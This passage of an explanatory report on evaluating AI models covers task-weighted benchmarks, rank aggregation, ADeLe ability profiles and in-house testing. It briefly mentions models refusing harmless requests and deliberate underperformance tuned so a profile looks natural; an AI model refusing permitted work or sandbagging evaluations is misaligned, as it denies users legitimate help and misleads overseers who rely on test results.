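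A sector's share of the economy can still be a poor guide to how much of its work a language model might do. Much of the work in a hospital or factory is physical, and when Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) presented the paper at a conference, they narrowed its description to "knowledge-work tasks". GDPval would also cover less than 7 percent of the tasks in the O*NET catalogue, even if each of its tasks matched a different one.

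*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds a set called GDPWorks, whose 83 tasks cover 36 more occupations, such as purchasing managers and bioinformatics scientists. The new tasks take an expert a median of 4.0 hours and come with a median of six reference files, compared with 2.34 hours and one file for GDPval. The paper warns that GDPWorks isn't weighted by share of GDP, so someone who averages the two sets will cover 80 occupations but can no longer say that the mix follows the economy.

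In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released a test based on the opposite principle. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the strongest models earn a high return, so they consider it a mistake to weight a general test by share of GDP or by the O*NET catalogue. They included 206 tasks from 11 domains, among them chip design, cybersecurity, law and the development of AI by AI, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

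GDPx has plenty of room to measure progress, since the best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 12 percent. Its tasks are also closer to some real assignments than GDPval's. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which the model has to find the facts in about 2,000 files, whereas GDPval puts everything the model needs in the prompt.

The choice of domains, however, depends on a forecast of where the money will be, and an insurer gets no direct evidence even if the forecast is right. The weights don't follow the forecast closely either. According to Under30CEO, every domain counts equally, though materials science and software engineering are unlikely to bring in the same revenue.

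GDPx includes law among its domains, but nearly every model scored zero in law and finance at launch. The overall ranking came almost entirely from the other nine domains, so a law firm would learn little from it. The best model varied among those nine. Kan and colleagues report that Opus 5.5 won in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra in materials science and AI development. Meta's Muse Wonder Full was the best at cybersecurity, partly because other companies' safety filters block some requests.

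Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) published two leaderboards in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* because of those filters. The main one covers all domains. In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra led it with 19.3 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4 percent. The other drops the three domains where filters sometimes intervene and gives partial credit for incomplete work. They write that one could argue for either as the correct leaderboard. The main one suits a security company that has to work with the filters on, at least for its own domain, because the other leaves out cybersecurity.

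### Records of real use

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, so they could sample test tasks from those records. Anthropic's Economic Index, for instance, sorts conversations with Claude by O*NET task. Sampling this way would base the weights on what people do instead of on guesses about which sectors matter, and companies could update the mix as habits change.

The way people use AI changes quickly. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, found that business users' weekly requests to its large reasoning models grew 3.5-fold per active user between 20 April and 22 November, while their requests to all models grew only 1.4-fold. A test that copied April's mix of requests could have been well out of date by the autumn.

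The study also found that departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to shift more of their requests to the large models. The correlation was 0.34, which could easily be due to chance with only 19 departments. OpenAI concludes that benchmarks may help to forecast usage but don't capture everything that drives it.

Records can also show where a model succeeds, if someone judges the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed tasks on their own for the company's researchers. The estimated rates were 79 percent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them, and 25 percent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

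Usage records leave out people who don't use AI and contain little from those who rarely do. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries for the OECD. In most OECD and G20 countries, between 60 and 75 percent of adults used generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10 percent used it for work every day. Records of requests at work therefore come largely from a minority of adults. Use also varies by job. OpenAI found that technical staff used its large reasoning models more than sales and administrative staff did.

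People also stop asking for things a model does badly. Suppose a firm's staff first ask for equal numbers of summaries and contract comparisons, and the model gets 90 percent of the summaries right but only 30 percent of the comparisons. Its overall success rate is 60 percent. After a few weeks, most of the staff have given up on comparisons, which now make up a tenth of the requests. The success rate has risen to 84 percent, though the model hasn't changed.

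Suppose a new model gets 80 percent of comparisons right and is no better at summaries. The overall score rises only from 84 to 89 percent if the tasks are weighted by the recent records, but from 60 to 85 percent if they are weighted by what the staff originally wanted. Weighting by the records therefore gives the least credit for improvement on the task where the old model had failed.

The same process makes trends hard to interpret. At OpenAI, agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. But the company cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents improved by more than the figures suggest if staff chose more ambitious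 tasks, and by less if staff learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

Usage records don't show uses that nobody has tried yet. A count of requests also gives a birthday poem the same weight as a question about a drug dose, though a wrong answer about the dose could kill someone. A ministry that builds its test from usage records should therefore also ask staff which tasks they have given up trying to do with the model, and which they would try if it were better. It should also add the rare tasks on which an error would be serious, and give them weights that reflect the harm.

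### Counting wins

After choosing their tasks, testers still have to combine the results, which may be in different units, such as percentages, seconds and ratings. HELM avoids mixing units by using only the order of the models. It compares every pair of models on each task and ranks the models by the share of these comparisons they win.

The order of two models can then depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose model A is better than model B on the first two of three tasks and worse on the third, so A leads by two wins to one. Then someone adds two weak models, C and D.

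| Task | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |

A beats all three rivals on each of the first two tasks and none on the third, for 6 wins. B beats C and D on each of the first two tasks and all three rivals on the third, for 7 wins. B now leads, although neither A's answers nor B's have changed.

The new models' results do show that A did badly enough on the third task for two weak models to beat it. But how much this counts against A depends on how many such models happen to be in the table. If C and D were versions of B that its developer had entered, the developer would have gained first place without improving B.

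The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no way of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. With three or more models, no rule can always produce a consistent overall ranking and also meet three modest conditions:

- If every task puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single task decides the overall ranking by itself.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

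Counting wins violates the third condition. Ranking each pair of models by which one does better on a majority of tasks satisfies all three conditions, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

The theorem doesn't apply to averaging the scores themselves, because averaging uses the size of each difference. C and D can't change A's or B's average. If A had scored 80, 80 and 60 and B had scored 79, 79 and 75, B would have led from the start, by 77.7 to 73.3. But the tester has to assume that a point is worth the same on every test. If the first two tests were very hard and the third easy, A's one-point leads on the first two might be worth more than B's 15-point lead on the third.

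### Diverse tasks or a stable ranking

Zhang and Hardt measured how much rankings change in practice, which Arrow's theorem doesn't predict. They studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that count wins. They rated each benchmark's diversity from 0, if all its tasks rank the models identically, to 1, if the tasks' rankings are unrelated. Then they searched for the seemingly irrelevant change that would disturb the overall ranking most.

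For benchmarks that count wins, Zhang and Hardt tested how adding weaker models changed the ranking of the top ones. They ranked the top fifth of the models on their own, then used an algorithm to choose which of the others to add. In more than half of these benchmarks, at least one top model moved by half the length of the list or more.

For benchmarks that average scores, the change was replacing some of the correct answers with random ones. As with ImageNot's wrong labels, this should lower the scores on a task without changing its order of models. If a share $\alpha_j$ of the answers to task $j$ stays intact, model $i$'s average becomes

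$$\bar{s}_i' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\alpha_j s_{ij} + (1-\alpha_j)\,p_j\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $s_{ij}$ is model $i$'s original score on task $j$, and $p_j$ is the score for guessing on that task. The term with $p_j$ is the same for every model, so it can't affect the ranking. The rest is a weighted average of the original scores, with weights $\alpha_j$. Adding noise to a task therefore affects the ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight, so the experiment also shows how far the ranking depends on the weights.

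Zhang and Hardt measured instability as the share of model pairs that changed order, and found that its correlation with diversity was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that count wins. SuperGLUE's tasks mostly agree (diversity 0.13), and the worst change reversed 12 percent of the pairs. The six tasks in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular public ranking, disagreed far more (0.82), and the worst change reversed 54 percent. Even when no task could count more than twice as much as another, one of the 100 models moved about 45 places.

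These are the most disruptive changes the algorithm could find, so a typical user's weights would change the rankings less. The Open LLM figures also cover only the top 100 of several thousand models, and many of those 100 probably had similar scores. But better averaging can't remove the basic trade-off. The combined ranking depends on whose priorities set the weights unless all the tasks rank the models the same way, in which case a tester could have used just one of them.

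*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines when a consistent ranking is still possible. It uses HELM's results on MMLU and treats each metric as a voter. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on which others are included. On world history, adding Llama-2, the least accurate of 16 models, put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. *Beyond Arrow* reports similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

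Searching turns up such circles in most subjects, but they are uncommon overall. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94 percent of the cases Gordienko and colleagues tried, compared with 67 percent for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent when all three metrics were versions of accuracy, but only 81 percent of the time when one metric measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. As in Zhang and Hardt's experiments, the ranking is more reliable when the criteria are more alike.

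Reversals can also be rare. *Better than Average* (2021) examines a method that turns pairwise wins into ratings, much as in chess. The paper constructs a case with three test items in which adding a third system removes one system's lead over another, but a search of real results found no such case with more than ten items.

When voting produces a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting a shortlist, the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. They tested this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection. Voting produced a complete ranking on 40 datasets, and on another 21 one model beat all the others. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist excluded some of the models. A ministry could then choose from the shortlist using the criterion that matters most to it, such as accuracy.

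*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applies several voting rules to benchmarks and concludes that there is no universally right way to rank systems on many tasks. Ranking is easier for a reader with a definite set of uses, because those uses determine how much weight each task should get.

### Reweighting an index for one's own uses

Anyone can reweight a published index if its publisher also gives the separate scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version of the company's Intelligence Index that gives 25 percent of the weight to knowledge work, 25 percent to coding, and the other half to other tests. A law firm that writes little code might prefer the weights in the third column below. The two models in the table and their scores are invented.

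| Category | Published weight | Firm's weight | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 25% | 70% | 50 | 58 |
| Coding | 25% | 5% | 70 | 58 |
| Everything else | 50% | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| **Published index** | | | **60** | **59** |
| **Firm's index** | | | **53.5** | **58.5** |

The firm can tell that Q suits it better without knowing the exact weights. Q is 8 points ahead in knowledge work and P is 12 points ahead in coding, so P has the higher combined score only if coding gets more than two thirds the weight of knowledge work, as it probably would at a software company.

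The weights should reflect both how often a task comes up and how much a better result is worth, so ten contract reviews a week could deserve more weight than 500 emails. If the firm counts tasks from its own AI records, it should add back the ones its lawyers have stopped trying with AI.

The scores also have to be in comparable units. AA-Briefcase, the largest part of the knowledge-work category, gives a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, and a 100-point difference in rating isn't the same as 100 percentage points. Dividing each test's scores by their spread across the models in the table is a common solution, but the spread changes when someone adds a weak model, which brings back the problem with C and D. It is safer to choose two reference models, set one's score on every test to 0 and the other's to 100, and keep those values fixed. The firm should still check that the gap between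 the reference models is worth about the same on each test, and adjust the weights if it isn't.

Some of the firm's work may have no matching test. Suppose 30 percent of it is negotiation, and the firm's index covers only the other 70 percent. The firm can calculate how much better P would have to be at negotiation to overturn Q's 5-point lead, rather than assume that Q leads there too. The answer is 0.7 × 5 / 0.3, or about 12 points. If a gap that large seems plausible, the firm needs to test negotiation before it chooses.

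A category can also be too broad. The test closest to contract review is probably GDP.pdf, in which a model answers questions about a long document and an answer passes only if it meets every requirement. It makes up only 5 percent of the published index. The firm might want to raise that to 50 percent, but this makes the total noisier. If an index has ten tests, each with an independent margin of error of 10 points, an equal average has a margin of about 3 points. If one test gets half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the margin is about 5 points, as large as Q's lead.

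Before relying on the result, the firm should double and halve each of the main weights in turn. If the same model stays ahead by more than the margin of error, the firm can stop refining the weights. If the other model takes the lead, the firm should keep both on its shortlist. If the firm gives nearly all the weight to GDP.pdf, it can skip the index and read that test's results directly.

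## Predicting performance on new tasks from ability profiles

Reweighting an index doesn't help with work that none of its tests cover, such as a law firm's negotiations. To decide whether it can move a piano it has never seen, a removal company can compare the piano's weight and size with what its van can carry. Some researchers want to make the same kind of comparison for AI by describing tasks and models on the same scales. If this works, evaluators won't have to list a model's uses in advance.

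Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed such a method, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026.

### Rating what an item demands

ADeLe rates each test item on 18 *demand scales*. Eleven measure how much the item requires of particular abilities, such as understanding text, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five measure how much knowledge it requires, with law, medicine and engineering grouped under "applied sciences". The last two measure how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it, both of which can make an item harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. Zhou and colleagues also record the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75 percent for a multiple-choice question with four options.

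The scales run from 0 to "5 or more". As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can meet a demand at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was out might be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for working with numbers.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. For each scale, GPT-4o received a written description of the levels, with three example items per level, and reasoned step by step before giving a score.

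The ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests what its makers say it does. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its items also require considerable ability on most of the other scales, so a model can fail them for many reasons. Several tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of demand levels that they can hardly distinguish a good reasoner from a very good one.

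### Reading abilities from success curves

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on all the items. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they plot its success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve. At each level they use only items with no higher demand on another scale, so a failure on an item rated 3 for logic is unlikely to be caused by a chemistry demand of 5. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should get about half the items right at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. A model's abilities on all 18 scales make up its *ability profile*.

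The number of hard items in a test affects a model's average score much more than its measured ability. Llama answered 62 percent of the natural science items correctly. If someone copied the 699 hardest ones 500 times, Llama's average would fall below 40 percent, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

The profiles show that larger models know more, while models trained to reason at length before answering are better at logic, mathematics, and identifying relevant information. The reasoning models also did better at understanding other minds, though only about 300 items tested that.

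### Predicting success on new items

Zhou and colleagues train a separate random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether each model will get a new item right. They train it on the ratings of items the model has already attempted and on whether the model succeeded. The forest then predicts the result on a new item from that item's ratings alone. It doesn't use the ability profile, which is a summary for human readers.

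They compared this predictor with two that work from the text of the questions. One is a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success, and the other is a random forest that takes the average of the question's word embeddings as input. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

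| Information used by the predictor | New items from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text (word embeddings) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the ratings are no better than the fine-tuned Llama's at distinguishing successes from failures. They do better on tasks and benchmarks left out of the training data, which are closer to an unforeseen use. Their probabilities are also more realistic. On unfamiliar benchmarks, they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

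But the ratings' lead over the fine-tuned Llama varies by model. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ratings predicted GPT-4o's results with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with Llama's 0.74. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the scores were 0.71 and 0.70. The last row of the table also shows that much of the predictive success comes from how a question is built rather than from the abilities it requires. AUROC measures how well a predictor sorts one model's successes from its failures, so these figures don't measure how often the method would pick the better of two models for a job.

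### A constructed example: one task and two profiles

Suppose a law firm compares two invented models, P and Q, on three scales to choose one for reviewing long supplier contracts, which requires careful reading but only simple logic. The table also includes a short legal puzzle from an exam for comparison.

| | Reading | Legal knowledge | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands of contract review | 4 | 3 | 2 |
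| Demands of the puzzle | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Abilities of P | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Abilities of Q | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

Zhou and colleagues also tested simple formulas that compare abilities with demands directly. Without its term for guessing, one of them is

$$S = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-d_i)}}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's ability on scale $i$, $d_i$ is the task's demand on that scale, and $n$ is the number of scales. Each fraction is 0.5 when ability equals demand and approaches 1 as ability rises further above demand. The formula takes the geometric mean of these fractions, so one very low value can greatly reduce the result.

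For contract review, P's three fractions are 0.27, 0.88 and 0.95, for a score of 0.61. Q's are 0.62, 0.62 and 0.73, for a score of 0.66. Q scores higher even though P has the higher average ability, because P's extra ability in logic doesn't make up for its poor reading. On the puzzle, P leads by 0.73 to 0.45. A firm that chose by exam results would pick the wrong model for its contracts.

The ranking also depends on how far a strength can make up for a weakness. An ordinary average of the fractions would put P ahead on contract review, by 0.70 to 0.66. Zhou and colleagues got the best predictions from a compromise close to the geometric mean, which here still favours Q. Even that was less accurate than the trained predictors on familiar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.88 for GPT-4o, and 0.73 against 0.85 for o1. A lead as small as Q's is therefore a reason for the firm to try both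 models.

### Inferring abilities from the scores

Other researchers let the scores reveal what the abilities are. *Factor analysis* assumes that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, plus error:

$$x = Lf + e$$

The vector $x$ holds one model's scores, $f$ holds its hidden abilities, or factors, $e$ holds the errors, and $L$ contains the weights. The method estimates the weights based on which scores rise and fall together across a group of models, and the researcher then chooses a name for each factor. BenchPress is a similar method that predicts missing benchmark scores from two factors.

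Factor analysis can find different factors in different groups of models. Kearns (2025) reviews two such studies in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models in 2023 and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac's later and larger study found one dominant general factor. Kearns reports that this factor explains 66 percent of the variance, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite 85 percent. The ADeLe Team attributes such disagreements partly to the changing population of models. Factor analysis won't find an ability that every model in a group has, or that none has, because that ability can't explain any differences between them.

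Kearns's main objection is that the factors often just measure model size. The evidence for this is mixed. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, but in Ilić and Gignac's data, model size explained only a quarter of the variation in the general factor.

*Scaling laws* predict a model's scores from its size or the computing power used to train it. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues combined this approach with ability profiles. They summarised seven benchmark scores for each of 77 models in three numbers, assumed that these numbers rise with training compute at a rate that differs between model families, and predicted performance on harder tasks. This worked better than predicting from compute alone. Kearns objects that their summary treats all the variation in scores as real, including variation caused by errors such as wrong answer keys,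 so it fits the observed benchmarks too closely.

Kearns proposes an alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, in which an AI model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities determine its scores, with some error. When fitted to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, it described the data better than factor analysis once the number of parameters was taken into account, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method did.

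*Item response theory*, the basis of Epoch's index, assumes that one ability is enough to describe a model, and that a model with more of it has a better chance on every item. Its simplest form is Epoch's formula without the slopes. As with that index, adding new models can shift the estimates, and an item that no model has attempted has no estimated difficulty.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, avoid the last problem by predicting an item's difficulty from the features of the task given in its description. They estimate abilities from the scores.

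These results don't show which approach predicts best, because Kearns predicts scores on whole sets of tasks while Zhou and colleagues predict single answers. The choice depends mostly on what data exist. If a dozen models have already been tested on a task, factor analysis or item response theory can estimate how other models would score on it, provided they have scores on related tests. If no model has been tested on that kind of work, someone has to describe the work, as in ADeLe.

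### Can a language model's ratings be trusted?

Five people checked GPT-4o's ratings on a sample of 50 items for each scale. Three of them rated each item independently, and they then discussed any large differences. GPT-4o's agreement with the ratings the group settled on averaged 0.86, on an index where researchers usually accept 0.7 as good agreement. The people's agreement with each other had averaged 0.83 before the discussion.

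All five raters had co-written the paper, so the check shows only that people who know the scales well can agree with GPT-4o. It would be more convincing with outside raters. Agreement was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences, the scale that includes law. Some of the raters also lacked the expertise to judge the hardest items. A similar problem arose when Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to find wrong answer keys. A reviewer examined 50 of the items it had flagged most strongly, agreed with GPT-4o on 32 percent of them and couldn't tell for 62 percent.

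Zhou and colleagues reply that no true levels exist to compare the ratings with, but that successful prediction also supports them. This is good evidence that the ratings aren't noise, because noise wouldn't predict success on unfamiliar tasks. The evidence that the scales measure what their names suggest is weaker, because if GPT-4o gave higher "logical reasoning" ratings to anything that looked hard, the ratings would still predict failure. The scale for learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two others, so the 18 scales probably contain fewer than 18 separate pieces of information. A predictor using only six of the ratings was almost as accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks, at 0.74.

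GPT-4o helped grade the answers and was also one of the 15 models tested. It was the most predictable model, but Llama-3.1-405B was nearly as predictable, so any advantage from helping with the grading was probably small.

### Long tasks with tools

The first version of ADeLe covers only text, and its makers excluded tasks that need long answers or have several valid ones. A contract review has both features. The ADeLe Team says this version predates much more capable models and agents, and has asked for help with newer versions. One scale rates how long a task would take a person, but that doesn't show whether an agent will find the right file or recover from a mistake halfway through.

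Ge and colleagues tested a similar approach for coding agents on four benchmarks. They had a language model rate 15 features of each task, such as how easy it is to verify the solution. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based only on the problem statement predicted success on new tasks with an AUROC of 0.79. Adding the existing code, the tests and a correct solution raised this to 0.85. Much of a coding task's difficulty therefore seems to depend on details that are not in the problem statement.

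A company deciding whether to give an agent a job has the request and the code, but no correct solution yet. Leaving the solution out made little difference to predictions on SWE-bench Verified, where the AUROC was 0.83. On GSO, a benchmark for making software run faster, the AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.73.

Predictions for whole new benchmarks were much weaker. The best set of features reached 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, while a model given all the results reached 0.91 on both. Ge and colleagues describe such predictions as a coarse first estimate. Such an estimate could help someone design a test, but it isn't enough to decide which jobs an agent can do without supervision.

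### When the conditions cause the failure

A demand profile describes an item, but the item's difficulty can also depend on how it is presented to the model. ChatGPT-5.2, for instance, read photographed pages far less accurately than the digital originals. The text-only scales would rate both versions the same, so a predictor based on them would forecast no drop in accuracy. Scales for image quality could fix this particular problem, and Zhou and colleagues encourage others to extend the method to images and robotics. But someone has to know that a condition matters before writing a scale for it, so unforeseen uses would remain partly a problem.

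The software around a model also affects its results. Ge and colleagues give the model and its software separate abilities and add them together. Their method predicted the results of new combinations almost as well as if it had already seen them, with an AUROC of 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified compared with a maximum of 0.95. It worked only when the model and the software had each appeared in other combinations, and it may stop working as developers train models for their own software.

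A model's behavioral tendencies, or propensities, can also make it fail at work it is able to do, for example if it refuses a harmless request. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes measuring propensities as well as abilities.

Zhou and colleagues suspect instead that predictions are weaker on unfamiliar benchmarks because their 63 tasks leave out many combinations of demands, and they expect better coverage to restore most of the accuracy. Their data can't rule this out. But all 20 benchmarks consist of written questions with clear answers, so even fully restored accuracy wouldn't show how well the method predicts performance on work with real clients.

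### Do profiles last?

An advantage of ADeLe is that a model's ability scores don't depend on which other models are tested. Llama's score of 4.3 in natural science will stay the same however good later models are, as long as the items and their ratings don't change. But if a newer, stricter model replaces GPT-4o as the rater, old and new profiles won't be comparable until someone rates the old items again.

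The battery also has few items at level 5, and o1 already answered 84 percent of all the items correctly. Some models have ability scores above 5, which are estimated by extending the fitted curve beyond the data. To fit the curve, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give that assumption half of the total weight. Differences between strong models' ability scores may therefore be less reliable than they appear. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of descriptions, for levels 5 to 10, to apply to items that now get the top rating.

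A profile describes one version of a model, so each new version needs to be tested again. A shorter set of 6,179 items gives nearly the same profiles at less than half the cost. The items are public, though, so developers may train on them. Zhou and colleagues also warn of deliberate underperformance. A developer that wanted a model to look weak could use the published scales to choose which items the model should fail, so that its profile looked natural.

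## Testing the system in the use itself

A law firm can find out how well a model reviews its supplier contracts by having the model review some and asking its lawyers to mark the results. This gives more direct evidence than an exam score or an ability profile. A careless test can still mislead, and the firm has to make most of the important choices before it sees any of the model's work.

### Building a small test

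The firm should start with real cases, drawn at random from last year's files. Finished cases are best, because the firm may already know the right answers. TechRadar's *What if we treated the Nvidia GB10 as an employee* describes how the hardware site Serve The Home automated its reports on article views and newsletter figures. The site compared models on about 1,000 past requests for which it already had the correct results. Smaller models did well on simple requests but made more errors on complex ones.

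A law firm testing an AI system on contract review rarely has a definitive list of the clauses the system should flag. A contract that later led to a dispute shows at least one clause that somebody should have caught, so the firm may want to add a few such contracts to the test. It should score them separately, because they would be far more common in the test than in its caseload and would skew the overall score.

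The firm should choose a prompt using one set of contracts and test it on another set, held back until the end. Otherwise, luck is likely to inflate the chosen prompt's score. Suppose the staff try ten prompts on the same 50 contracts, and each prompt would succeed 80 percent of the time in the long run. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score nearly 89 percent on average.

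Next, the firm needs to define a passing review. It might decide that a review passes if it flags every clause a partner would insist on changing and raises no more than five false alarms. Two lawyers can try this rule on ten old reviews by their colleagues, discuss where they disagree, and rewrite it. The firm should also decide in advance how many reviews must pass for it to buy the system, because people who have already read a fluent review are tempted to lower the standard to fit it.

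The markers shouldn't know which model wrote which review. Someone else can remove the names, put all the reviews into one template and shuffle them. Mixing in reviews by the firm's own junior lawyers provides a human baseline. If the lawyers' reviews pass only 80 percent of the time, a model whose reviews pass 85 percent of the time looks much better than it would compared with a perfect lawyer.

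Finally, the firm has to test the model inside the software its staff will use. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports results from ShellBench, a test of personal errands released in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in the agent program Pi, but worse in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 percent in Pi and 38.1 percent in Claude Code. The choice of model generally affected scores more than the choice of software did, but the software mattered more for the stronger models.

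### How many cases are enough?

If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen cases pass, the 95 percent margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the system passes 90 of 100 cases, the margin of error is 5.9 percentage points, so the long-run pass rate is probably between 84 and 96 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

When no case fails, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero, so the firm needs a different calculation. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases would be $0.99^n$, which first drops below 5 percent at 299 cases. The firm therefore needs about 300 cases without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 percent. As a shortcut, $n$ cases without a failure show that the rate is probably below $3/n$, so 100 reviews without a failure rule out only rates above about 3 percent.

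Even a good system will often miss this target. One that fails 0.5 percent of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. If the firm allows one failure, it needs 473 cases to support the same conclusion.

Testing single steps can make it practical to check a system against a strict target. Serve The Home found that larger models got more than 99.9 percent of steps right. Confirming that would take about 3,000 steps without an error, which 1,000 requests with at least three steps each would provide. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they may not be if one badly worded request causes errors at several steps.

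Two models should review the same contracts, because the comparison then depends only on the contracts where their results differ. Suppose that out of 100 contracts, both models pass on 80, both fail on 3, only P passes on 12 and only Q passes on 5. P leads by 92 to 85. But if the models were equally good, each of the 17 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about 14 percent of the time. The firm has some reason to prefer P, but not enough to pay a lot more for it.

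Repeated tries at the same case can't replace tries at different cases. The technology publication VentureBeat planted five kinds of bug in its own survey software, about 8,400 lines of code, and gave each of four models three tries at each bug. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 10 of the 15 tries, for about $89, and Opus 5.5 on 9, for about $29. Every model fixed the easiest bug all three times and none ever fixed the hardest, so all the differences between models come from the other three bugs. That is too few to show which model is better at fixing VentureBeat's software, but the test does show that Opus costs much less per fix, $3.22 compared with $8.90.

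Opus also passed 10 tries in a second round, when VentureBeat let it take 100 steps per try instead of 70. The arbitrary step limit therefore affected the result as much as the choice between the two models did.

### What journalists wanted from a test

People who know the work well often find it hard to say what a good result is. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a day-long workshop where 23 journalism practitioners tried to design tests for AI models. They worked in small groups on six uses, such as summarising and fact checking, and six values, such as accuracy and timeliness.

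Tasks that sounded standard varied from one newsroom job to the next. For summaries that go straight to readers, the participants cared about length and whether people would keep reading. For a reporter's background research, they cared more about bias and the attribution of sources. Someone who needs a particular date wants one precise result, while someone starting an investigation wants every relevant document, even if many irrelevant ones come with them. Some participants would accept lower accuracy in a tool for colleagues than in one for the public.

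The practitioners also disagreed about which data to use for tests. A newsroom's internal files reflect the work it cares about, but outsiders can't check a test built on them. Published material avoids that problem but is more likely to end up in training data. It was unclear whose judgement should define a right answer, since editors, lawyers and readers want different things from the same story.

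Some of the group wanted a standard benchmark for the whole industry. Many preferred a "cookbook" that would help each newsroom write its own test, and Li and colleagues built a prototype. It has three documents that combine explanation with working code, each based on a published investigation and the records behind it. One uses 1,500 reports of unwanted sexual behaviour on apps from Apple's store. Other newsrooms can change the prompt, the models or the dataset, and see a rough cost estimate before running anything.

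This arrangement lets organisations share a testing method without sharing their data. Several law firms, for example, could agree on a marking rule and a procedure without showing one another their contracts. The workshop is good evidence of what practitioners want to know, but it doesn't show whether tests built this way predict performance better than ordinary benchmarks. Finding that out would require tracking how the models perform in use.

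### An employer tests models on its own work

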